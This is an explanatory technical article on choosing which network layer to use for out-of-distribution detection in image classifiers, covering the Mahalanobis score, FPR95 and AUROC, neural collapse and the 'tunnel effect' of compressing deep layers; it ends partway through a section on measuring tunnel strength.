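# Which network layer to use for out-of-distribution detection, and the tunnel effect

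## Layers, scores and unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of recognizing that an input differs in kind from the data a neural network was trained on. Image classifiers need this check because they have no label for "none of these". A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of the ten to a photograph of a house number or an image of static, often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. A medical system that fails in this way gives the doctor a wrong diagnosis with high confidence and no warning.

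One common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to measure a trained network's internal activations, without changing the network. These activations tend to fall in different regions for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A detector can use activations from any layer, and most use the layer just before the classifier. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) gave a reason to doubt this choice in *The Tunnel Effect*. They found that in large enough image classifiers, the later layers mainly compress the representations that the earlier layers have built.

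### One image through a classifier

ResNet-18 is a common convolutional network, and the version that researchers use for small images can take a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. The first layer slides a set of small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are large wherever the image locally resembles the filter's pattern. Later layers apply filters to the previous layer's maps. ResNet-18 has four stages. From one stage to the next, the grid halves in width and height and the number of maps doubles, so the first stage ends with 64 maps of 32 × 32 numbers and the last with 512 maps of 4 × 4. A block is a run of consecutive layers that counts as one unit of depth. Some authors use the word for a pair of convolutions, others for a whole stage.

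Global average pooling then replaces each map with its mean, which turns 512 grids into one vector of 512 numbers. This vector is the output of the penultimate layer, also called the last hidden layer. A linear classifier then multiplies the vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias to produce one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

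The averaging works at any depth. If layer $\ell$ produces $M$ maps of $D \times D$ numbers each, taking the mean of every map gives a vector of length $M$, called the features (or embedding) of that layer. The mean records how strongly a pattern occurred in the image but not where. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and carry one vector per patch through a stack of blocks, so the same average can be taken over patches. Many of them also carry one extra vector that represents the whole image. Features near the input reflect edges and simple textures, and features from later layers reflect object parts and categories (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025, *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*).

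Researchers prefer the penultimate layer partly because its output is already a short vector. Its features also feed a linear classifier, so training has to push the classes apart there until flat boundaries can divide them, and it acts less directly on earlier layers. The softmax probabilities one step later can mislead, because they can be near one for an input far from all the training data, provided it lies well to one side of the decision boundary. For this reason, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, argued for using the features instead. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, say that later work mostly used penultimate activations on the assumption that they are the most informative, and dispute that assumption.

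### A score, a threshold and two metrics

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the detector treats the input as in-distribution (ID), meaning like the data the network was trained on; otherwise it flags the input as out-of-distribution (OOD). Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses the largest softmax probability as the score. Builders usually have no examples of the OOD inputs the detector will face, so they set the threshold from ID data alone, commonly so that 95% of held-out ID images score at or above it.

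FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that pass a threshold set so that 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower is better. For example, if 19 of 20 ID test images score 0.6 or more, the threshold is 0.6. If 5 of 20 OOD images also score at least 0.6, FPR95 is 25%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. If three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three OOD images score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the ID image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Random scores give 50% on average. A value far below 50% means that the score separates the two groups in reverse order.

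A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) applied the softmax baseline to a network trained on CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet images as the OOD inputs. The AUROC was 95.3% and FPR95 was 34.7%. The score therefore ranked a random pair of one ID and one OOD image correctly about 19 times in 20, but a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted about a third of the OOD images. Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs wrongly flags about fifty ID inputs for every OOD input the network receives.

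Published FPR95 figures are also not always comparable, because papers differ on which class is positive. Most count ID inputs as positive, as above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that runs nearly 40 detectors under common rules, counts OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. AUROC is the same under either convention.

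### New classes, new appearances, and the datasets

An input can be unfamiliar because it belongs to a new class (semantic shift) or because a known class looks different (covariate shift). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as separate axes. It illustrates semantic shift with a system that encounters a bicycle for the first time, and covariate shift with a system used at night on familiar categories. OOD detection normally targets new classes, since a good classifier should still label a blurred photograph of a dog as a dog.

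In practice the test data mix semantic and covariate shift. House numbers, for example, differ from animals and vehicles in class, colour and texture. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing detectors rely mostly on covariate shift, although they are meant to detect semantic shift. It also reports that a simple probabilistic model of low-level statistics detects covariate-shifted images almost perfectly. Low-level statistics are easiest to extract near the input, so a shallow layer can do well on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with recognizing a new class.

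Near OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data and are harder to detect than far OOD inputs, which hardly resemble it. Hendrycks and Gimpel found this with a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire. The softmax baseline detected tweets with an AUROC of 80%, but weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire, with only 61%. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues separate near from far by content, counting other photographs of specific objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand varied classes make this separation difficult, so for ImageNet they group the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors perform on each. Near OOD datasets for ImageNet are therefore harder partly because they were grouped by difficulty.

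Six image datasets recur in the experiments:

| Dataset | What it holds | Usual role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as horse, cat and automobile | ID; near OOD for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | the same number and size of images, in 100 classes | ID; near OOD for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | digits 0 to 9 from street photographs of house numbers | far OOD |
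| LSUN | photographs of scenes, in ten categories | OOD for CIFAR networks |
| TinyImageNet | a 200-class subset of ImageNet | near OOD for CIFAR networks |
| ImageNet | about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes | ID for larger networks |

Liang and colleagues made two 32 × 32 pixel versions each of LSUN and TinyImageNet to match the CIFAR format, one by cropping a patch from each image and one by shrinking the whole image. The shrunken versions became popular, but *CSI* (2020) reports that a faulty resizing operation left artificial noise in them, so simple image statistics can identify them regardless of what the pictures show. A strong result from an early layer on resized LSUN is therefore weak evidence that the layer can detect new classes.

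### The Mahalanobis score

Much of the layer-by-layer evidence rests on the score that Lee and colleagues introduced. It treats each class as a cloud of points in feature space and asks how far a new point lies from the nearest cloud, in units of the clouds' own spread. Let $z_i$ be the features of training image $i$ at the chosen layer and $y_i$ its class, with $N$ images in all and $N_c$ in class $c$. The class means and the shared covariance matrix are

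$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

For a new input with features $z$, the squared distance to class $c$ and the score are

$$d_c(x) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c), \qquad S(x) = -\min_c d_c(x).$$

The minus sign makes a high score mean "familiar". Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, still start from this formula on penultimate features.

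The Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary (Euclidean) distance by including the inverse covariance. *ReMaD* (2026) points out that Euclidean distance suits spherical clusters, while the Mahalanobis distance also allows for ellipsoidal ones. If a class's features have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation, a point 10 units from the mean along the first axis has $d = 100/100 = 1$, which is ordinary. A point 5 units from the mean along the second axis has $d = 25/1 = 25$, which is extreme, even though it is closer by Euclidean distance. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN as the OOD data. The Mahalanobis score on the final features reached an AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for the softmax baseline, and an FPR95 of 45.5%, against 67.5%.

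Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes helps when each class has few training images. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, and a covariance matrix for 512 features estimated from 500 points has no inverse. Pooling the classes gives 50,000 points. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) used a separate matrix for each class, with networks that separated only two classes of chest X-ray.

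The Gaussian model also has a theoretical motive, which concerns the penultimate layer. If each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ is identical for every class and cancels in the probability of class $c$ given $z$. This leaves a softmax over linear functions of $z$, the same form as the network's own classifier. Lee and colleagues inferred that penultimate features might follow such Gaussians. However, a softmax classifier can be used with features of almost any distribution, so its presence doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian. The argument also covers only the layer that feeds the classifier. At earlier layers the Gaussian model is a working assumption, and Guglielmo and Masana doubt that it holds there for complex data and deep networks.

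Nothing in the formula ties it to one depth, though. To compute the score at layer $\ell$:

1. Run the training images through the network, take the feature maps at layer $\ell$, and average each map to get one vector per image.
2. Compute the class means, the shared covariance matrix and its inverse from these vectors.
3. For a new image, form the vector at the same layer, compute the distance to every class mean, and take the negative of the smallest.
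4. Set the threshold so that 95% of held-out ID images pass.

A single pass through the network yields the activations of all layers, so scoring many layers mainly requires extra memory to store a covariance matrix for each. Anthony and Kamnitsas computed a score after every operation in the network, while Lee and colleagues computed one at the end of each block and combined them in a weighted sum. Raw distances are not comparable across layers because, for Gaussian features, the average squared distance of an ID point to its own class mean equals the number of features. ID inputs therefore have squared distances near 64 at a layer with 64 feature maps and near 512 at a layer with 512. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the natural way to compare layers.

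### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that keep training after they classify every training image correctly. The last-layer features of each class shrink towards their class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as that symmetry allows. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees. The classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means, and the classifier ends up picking the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues found this pattern, called neural collapse, across three families of network and seven datasets. Training approaches it as a limit, and Kim and Yoon note that networks rarely reach it in full.

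### Detecting new data and learning from it

OOD generalization and OOD detection are different experiments. In the sense relevant to the tunnel effect, OOD generalization is how well a network's features serve a new task. The experimenter freezes the network, trains a linear classifier (a linear probe) on one layer's features using labelled images from a new dataset, and reports the probe's accuracy. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, probed them on ten classes of CIFAR-100, and called the probes' accuracy out-of-distribution performance. Others, including Zhang and colleagues, use "OOD generalization" for accuracy on the original classes under covariate shift.

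A probe can learn from labelled examples which directions in feature space separate the new classes, and it can amplify those directions even when they are faint. An OOD detector gets no new labels and usually no new images. It has only the ID statistics and a fixed rule, so it can detect new images only if their features already score as unusual under that rule.

A layer can therefore be good for detecting unfamiliar inputs but bad for telling their classes apart, or the reverse. If a layer of a CIFAR-10 network maps all apples and mushrooms to one point far from the ten class means, no probe on that layer can tell apples from mushrooms, but a distance-based detector flags them all. If another layer maps apples and mushrooms to two separate places within the broad cloud of frog points, a probe separates them easily, but the detector accepts them all as frogs.

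*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) measured generalization by probe error on new datasets and detection by FPR95, using the same networks for both. Layers with stronger neural collapse detected unfamiliar images better but generalized worse to new datasets. A drop in probe accuracy through the deeper layers therefore does not prove that those layers are bad at detection.

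## The tunnel effect: deep layers that compress instead of building features

Masarczyk and colleagues proposed that when a classifier has far more parameters than its task needs, only its early layers build increasingly complex features, whereas on the usual account every layer does so and adds to the final accuracy. They consider most modern architectures to be this large. The early layers, which they named the extractor, produce features that a linear classifier can separate into the right classes. The remaining layers, which they named the tunnel, compress those features. The tunnel adds little to accuracy on the training task and makes the features worse for learning other tasks.

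### Finding where the tunnel starts

They trained three families of networks. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) flattens the image into a list of numbers and passes it through fully connected layers, which had 1,024 units each in these experiments. VGG-19 stacks sixteen convolutional layers and three fully connected layers in sequence. ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18, and both have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which combines the CIFAR-10 images with 210,000 ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

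The tunnel is located by training a linear probe at every layer on the task the network has learned. It starts at the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, or 98% under a stricter rule. For a network that ends at 90% accuracy, those thresholds are 85.5% and 88.2%.

| Network | Training data | Start of tunnel, 95% rule | Start of tunnel, 98% rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
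| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 | layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 | layer 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | layer 17 | layer 17 |

For VGG-19, the 95% and 98% rules agree because probe accuracy climbs steeply and then flattens. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rises gradually over many layers, and raising the threshold from 95% to 98% shortens the tunnel from 14 layers to 5. The boundary in that network therefore depends largely on the choice of threshold. Later researchers criticised the 95% rule, which also allows a large gap between the probe and the full network. If a network ends at 94% accuracy, a probe that misclassifies 10.7% of images meets the rule, compared with 6% for the whole network. Layers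 that remove nearly half of the remaining errors then count as part of the tunnel.

A follow-up paper, *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025), used a 99% rule. In ordinarily trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, no layer before the last one met it, so these networks had no tunnel by that rule. The evidence for tunnels is therefore much stronger in VGGs and MLPs than in ResNets.

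### What happens to the features

Probe accuracy shows that the later layers add little. Three other measurements show what those layers do to the features.

The numerical rank of a layer is the number of directions in which its features vary appreciably. Masarczyk and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the features and counted the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ above $0.001\,\sigma_1$. These singular values are the variances along the matrix's principal directions. If they are 100, 20, 0.5 and 0.05, the cut-off is 0.1 and the rank is 3. In the MLPs and VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, the rank fell steeply in the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes. But because the cut-off depends on $\sigma_1$, the rank can also fall when a few leading directions grow and the others stay the same. A low rank therefore doesn't prove that information has disappeared, since it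 may remain in directions whose variance is small relative to the largest.

They also measured how the features spread within and between classes. With $C$ classes, $t_j$ images in class $j$, features $f_i$ and class means $\mu_j$, the two quantities are

$$V_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{t_j}\sum_{i \in j}\lVert f_i-\mu_j\rVert^2, \qquad V_{\text{between}} = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\lVert \mu_j-\mu_k\rVert^2 .$$

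Through the tunnel layers of VGG-19, within-class variance shrank and the distance between class means grew, much as they do in neural collapse.

The third measurement, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two layers. For a batch of images, one computes how similar every pair of images is at the first layer (a matrix $K$) and at the second (a matrix $L$), and then how well the two matrices agree:

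$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

where HSIC is a standard measure of dependence between two sets of similarities. A value of 1 means that the layers arrange the images identically, apart from rotation and overall scale. In an MLP with 12 hidden layers, the arrangement changed a great deal from one early layer to the next and hardly at all within the tunnel.

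ResNets fit this description less well. The rank of their representations stayed higher than in the other networks, and in ResNet-34 it jumped at layer 29, the end of the second-to-last stage, before falling. When Masarczyk and colleagues removed the skip connections, the jump disappeared and probe accuracy levelled off two layers earlier. Skip connections therefore seem to weaken the tunnel, but the rank without them was still higher than in VGGs, which remains unexplained.

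### The transfer test

When Masarczyk and colleagues probed their CIFAR-10 networks on ten classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the new classes rose across the extractor layers and fell across the tunnel layers. In most of their experiments, the last layer before the tunnel gave the highest accuracy on the new task.

For VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy started to decline at about layer 7 whether the probes had to learn few CIFAR-100 classes or many, so where the decline starts depends much more on the trained network than on the new data. When the networks were instead trained on subsets of CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10, training on more classes made the tunnel shorter and the decline start later.

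Of the other datasets tested, STL-10 lost the least accuracy in the tunnel. Nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10, though its images come from ImageNet. So the tunnel mostly compresses variation that isn't needed to tell the ten training classes apart.

Numerical rank and transfer accuracy fell together, and Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the compression. The two also jumped together at layer 29 of ResNet-34, and in the versions without skip connections, rank declined more smoothly and transfer accuracy deteriorated more. However, they did not change a layer's rank while holding everything else fixed in any of these tests. Deep layers might instead lose transfer accuracy because their features become specific to the training classes, with falling rank as a symptom. Whether an OOD detector also performs worse on these layers is a separate question.

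### When the tunnel forms and what changes its length

The tunnel appears very early in training. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 gradient steps. It stayed there for the rest of the 160 epochs, while the rank of the earlier layers tended to rise. The tunnel's weights also changed much less between saved checkpoints than the extractor's.

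Adding layers mostly lengthened the tunnel. The tunnel started at layer 4 in MLPs with 6, 8, 10 and 12 hidden layers, and at layer 7 in both VGG-16 and VGG-19. Masarczyk and colleagues concluded that a network allocates a fixed capacity to a task, however much it has available. Their ResNet results fit that conclusion poorly. On CIFAR-10, the extractor took up 13 layers in ResNet-18 and 20 in ResNet-34, so both the extractor and the tunnel grew with depth.

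The extractor's length also depended on the network's width and the number of classes. At a quarter of normal width, VGG-19's extractor grew from seven layers to eight, and ResNet-18's from 13 to 15. ResNet-34 was an exception, because its extractor was longer when the network was either narrower or wider than normal. When ResNet-34 was trained on three or five of the CINIC-10 classes, its tunnel started at layer 9, compared with layer 17 for all ten. The number of training images had less effect. VGG-19's extractor was the same length on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger CINIC-10.

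### Resetting, swapping and removing tunnel layers

Training barely changes the tunnel layers, but those small changes are essential to the finished network. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their initial random values, the network's accuracy fell badly.

Another experiment showed that a tunnel can work for a task it was never trained on. VGG-19 was trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and the extractor and tunnel were saved after each task. The first extractor scored 92.0% on the first task with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the tunnel from the second. The second extractor scored about 51% on the first task with either tunnel, so the forgetting had happened in the extractor. When the tasks had different numbers of classes, a tunnel trained on the larger number worked for both tasks, but one trained on the smaller number did not.

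The same experiment also measures what the tunnel loses. The extractor was kept fixed after training on the second task, and only a linear classifier was retrained on the first task's data. Accuracy on the first task recovered to 56.1% with the first task's tunnel between the extractor and the classifier, and to 74.4% with the classifier attached directly to the extractor. The difference of about 18 points reflects information about the first task that a linear classifier could use in the extractor's output but not in the tunnel's.

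VGG variants trained from the start with fewer convolutional layers matched the full network until they became shorter than its extractor, and they forgot less when trained on a second task. This is compatible with the reset result. A trained network depends on its tunnel because the later weights have adapted to the features from the layers below, and random weights scramble those features. A network trained without the extra layers never comes to depend on them.

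### Neural collapse below the last layer

Neural collapse offers one account of the tunnel. Papyan and colleagues described the last layer only, but Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, looked for the same geometry further down. They trained MLPs, convolutional networks and ResNets on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and SVHN. At each layer they split the total variance of the features into a within-class and a between-class part, and they called a layer collapsed when

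$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_T)} < \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \approx 0.2,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, $\Sigma_T$ the total covariance, and the trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the variances. In a collapsed layer, in other words, less than about a fifth of the variation is between images of the same class. The original condition is much stricter, since it requires the within-class variance to vanish.

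Every network that showed neural collapse at the end was collapsed from some layer onward. In those layers, classifying an image by its nearest class mean gave the same result as the network's own decision. The class means also approached the evenly spread arrangement, most clearly in the last few layers. In MLPs and ResNets, the weight matrices of the collapsed layers had ten dominant singular values, one per class, and the corresponding directions matched those of the class means. These layers therefore pass on the differences between classes and shrink most other variation.

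Further down, the features expanded into many dimensions and then contracted. Rangamani and colleagues interpret this as the network projecting images into a space where a decision boundary is easier to find, then keeping the most discriminative directions. These two stages closely resemble the extractor and the tunnel. The two transitions need not occur at the same layer, however, because a linear probe can separate classes that are still widely spread.

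They also fixed layers 7 to 10 of a ten-layer MLP as simplex frames, weight matrices with the evenly spread geometry of neural collapse, and trained only the layers below. Accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST did not fall, but it did when they fixed layers 2 to 6 as well. So the late layers of such an MLP need suitable weights, but these don't have to be learned. This is consistent with the reset experiment, where the weights were random and the layers below had adapted to different ones.

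Other networks show collapse in intermediate layers too. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) reports some degree of collapse in most intermediate layers across a range of architectures, activations and datasets, typically more in deeper layers. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports it below the last layer of networks that predict numbers instead of classes, with the features confined to a subspace that corresponds to the dimension of the target.

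These results describe compression in more detail but do not explain why training produces it, and Rangamani and colleagues left the theory to future work. Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse in the last phase of training, but the rank of the deep VGG-19 layers fell within 75 steps, so something must favour compression from the start.

### Why depth favours low rank

Theorists usually study neural collapse in the unconstrained features model, which replaces the early network with features that are free variables, trained together with the weights that follow. The deep version places several weight matrices after the features. This is an idealized extractor and tunnel. The extractor can produce any features, and theorists study what the later layers do with them.

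*Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) proves that, for two classes, the best solution is collapsed at every layer. The result fails with more classes. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) showed that depth alone is enough to make lower-rank solutions better than neural collapse. In earlier proofs, this preference came from weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

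The mechanism is a short calculation. Suppose the logits are the product of $L$ weight matrices and a feature matrix, and scale each of these $L+1$ matrices to a norm of 1, where the squared norm is the sum of the squared singular values. If a matrix has $r$ equal singular values, each must be $r^{-1/2}$. When the matrices line up, their singular values multiply, so each singular value of the product is $r^{-(L+1)/2}$. The norm of the product is then

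$$\sqrt{r}\cdot r^{-(L+1)/2} = r^{-L/2}.$$

Neural collapse with $K$ classes has rank $r = K-1$. With ten classes and four weight matrices, it gives a product of norm $9^{-2} = 1/81$, while a solution of rank 5 gives $5^{-2} = 1/25$, more than three times as large. This ratio grows exponentially with the number of layers. Larger logits mean higher confidence, which lowers the training loss once every training image is classified correctly. But low-rank solutions place the class means at narrower angles, so they separate the classes less well for their size. Garrod and colleagues suggest that they may also generalize worse.

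They proved that neural collapse is no longer the best solution with at least two weight matrices and six classes, or at least three matrices and four classes. It remains a local optimum, so training can still reach it. In the limit of infinite depth, and under some symmetry assumptions, the best solution has rank 2, with the class means spaced evenly around a circle. The bias towards low rank also acts during training, because larger singular values grow faster than smaller ones from the beginning. This fits the early onset of the tunnel better than a theory of the final state does. But wide networks with random initial weights are initially drawn towards neural collapse, which may be why the lowest-rank solutions are rare in practice.

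Their model has no nonlinear functions between its layers, unlike the networks in which researchers have observed tunnels. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) came closer to real training in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*. They proved that neural collapse emerges when gradient descent with weight decay trains an entire network, provided that the first layer is wide and the network ends in at least two linear layers. The proof does not cover the MLPs of Masarczyk and colleagues, which had nonlinear functions between their layers and were trained without weight decay. Those MLPs still had long tunnels, so weight decay is not necessary for tunnels to form.

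*Unpacking Softmax* comes closest to a controlled test of the cause. Softmax can divide the logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. When the temperature is high or the logits start out small, the probabilities are nearly equal, and the network can reduce its loss only by growing the logits. The logits grow fastest when the leading singular directions of successive layers line up, because their singular values then multiply. Only a few directions line up early in training, and as they come to dominate the features, the numerical rank falls. The gradient that updates a layer cannot have a higher rank than the features entering it, so this drop in rank limits what later updates can repair.

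Changing the initial size of the logits changed the length of the tunnel. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the first layer to reach 99% of the last layer's probe accuracy moved from the end of the network to 68% of its depth. The rank of the logits fell from 99 to 72, and the normalized drop in accuracy on new data from the best layer to the last rose from 16% to 51%. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 also compressed earlier and transferred worse, with the drop rising from 29% to 54%, but the rank of its logits was nine in both versions. The rank of the logits, at least, is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy on new data the deeper layers lose.

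### Cutting off the tunnel during training

A network whose last layers only compress should be able to do without them. The probe criterion can identify those layers only after training has finished, when most of the potential saving is gone. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, replaced it with a signal that they can compute after every epoch. Their method, Neural Network Simplification, uses the ratio of within-class to between-class variance at each layer, measured on 5% of the training images:

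$$\text{IFC} = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_B)},$$

where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means and IFC stands for inverse Fisher criterion. If a layer's ratio has risen since the end of the first epoch, they label the layer an extractor, on the reasoning that it is spreading images out in a richer space. If the ratio has fallen, they label it a compressor. When no label has changed for 15 epochs, they cut the network at the boundary, choosing the deeper option in doubtful cases, attach a single linear layer and continue training.

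The cut came 8% to 52% of the way through the training epochs. On CIFAR-10, it fell at about layer 4 in the 12-layer MLP and layer 7 in VGG-16, where the 95% rule had also placed the start of the tunnel. Two quite different criteria thus agree on the networks with the clearest tunnels. However, Sciandra and colleagues did not find a clear pattern of falling numerical rank in their MLPs. Only the last layer stood out, whereas Masarczyk and colleagues had seen the rank drop throughout the tunnel. The two groups trained their MLPs for different lengths of time and with different learning-rate schedules, which may explain the disagreement.

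Accuracy stayed about the same in most of the 21 combinations of network and dataset. The table shows some of them, and each figure is the average of five runs. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species at 224 × 224 pixels.

| Network | Data | Full network | Shortened network | Parameters removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP, 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 56.6% | 56.8% | 52% |
| ResNet-10 | CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 86.1% | 72% |
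| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 88.9% | 61% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 63.7% | 35% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 61.0% | 62.8% | 82–86% |
| ResNet-34 | CUB | 47.8% | 50.9% | 44% |
| ResNet-10 | CUB | 36.0% | 25.0% | 74% |

The range for VGG-16 comes from two different figures that Sciandra and colleagues report for the same cut. The share of parameters removed overstates the reduction in computation. The two fully connected layers near the end of a VGG have 4,096 units each, so the connections between them need almost 17 million weights, but these weights take little time to compute with. Over a whole training run, the method reduced the arithmetic by between 8% and 50%, with the largest reductions in MLPs.

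Replacing the trainable linear layer with a fixed simplex frame reduced the accuracy of ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 from 87.4% to 42.7%. Fixed frames worked in the MLPs of Rangamani and colleagues, but that success does not carry over to every network.

Cutting too early also hurt performance. A ResNet-10 on CIFAR-100 reached 61.0% when cut at layer 4, slightly above the full network's 59.5%. When cut at layer 2, it reached only 24.3% with a linear layer on the flattened feature maps and 45.4% with a linear layer on the averaged maps.

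The automatic cut failed badly only with ResNet-10 on the bird photographs, where accuracy fell by 11 points. Sciandra and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited capacity of a short network facing 200 similar classes. Depth seems to have mattered more than the number of parameters, since accuracy stayed at 36.5% when a different pruning method removed 70% of the same network's parameters by thinning its layers and keeping all of them. The late layers of ResNet-10 were still building features for that task.

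## What makes the tunnel longer, shorter or absent

ResNet-10 lost eleven points of accuracy on the bird photographs without its late layers, whereas VGG-16 lost nothing on CIFAR-100. Large networks therefore have tunnels of different lengths, and some have none. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks under varied conditions to find the causes, in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* They concluded that tunnels come mainly from training data with little variety, such as small images in a few classes. Their results also show that architecture has a strong influence, and later experiments found causes that Harun, Lee and colleagues had not tested.

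### Measuring the strength of a tunnel

Masarczyk and colleagues had trained only MLPs and convolutional networks, all on 32 × 32 pixel images. Harun and colleagues added vision transformers (ViTs), images of up to 224 × 224 pixels and a control for augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images). They trained 52 networks on ImageNet-100 (100 of the ImageNet classes) or parts of it, eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10. At every layer they trained linear probes on the original classes and on eight OOD datasets, which included photographs of flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. In total they trained 8,604 probes, covering 512 pairs of a network and an OOD dataset.

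They computed three metrics for each pair. The first is the percentage of OOD performance retained. If $a_m$ is the highest probe accuracy on the new dataset at any layer and $a_p$ the accuracy at the penultimate layer, then

$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m}.$$

When the penultimate layer is the best one, $r$ is 100% and there is no tunnel. Otherwise the tunnel starts at the best layer. One of the networks, VGGm-17, is a 17-layer VGG with global average pooling in place of the fully connected layers near the end. It was trained on ImageNet-100 at 32 × 32 pixels without augmentation. On a dataset of 102 flower species, a probe on its penultimate layer classified 15.0% of images correctly and a probe on its best layer about 54.2%, so $r = 100 \times 15.0/54.2 \approx 27.7\%$. On STL-10, whose ten classes are common animals and vehicles, $r$ was 84%. The network's average $r$ over the eight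 datasets was 46%.

The second metric is the Pearson correlation, across layers, between probe accuracy on the original classes and on the new dataset. The two accuracies rise together in an extractor and diverge in a tunnel, which lowers the correlation. The third, ID/OOD alignment, multiplies the network's accuracy on its own classes by its accuracy on the new ones, after subtracting chance from each:

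$$A = (\alpha_{\text{ID}} - c_{\text{ID}}) \times (\alpha_{\text{OOD}} - c_{\text{OOD}}).$$

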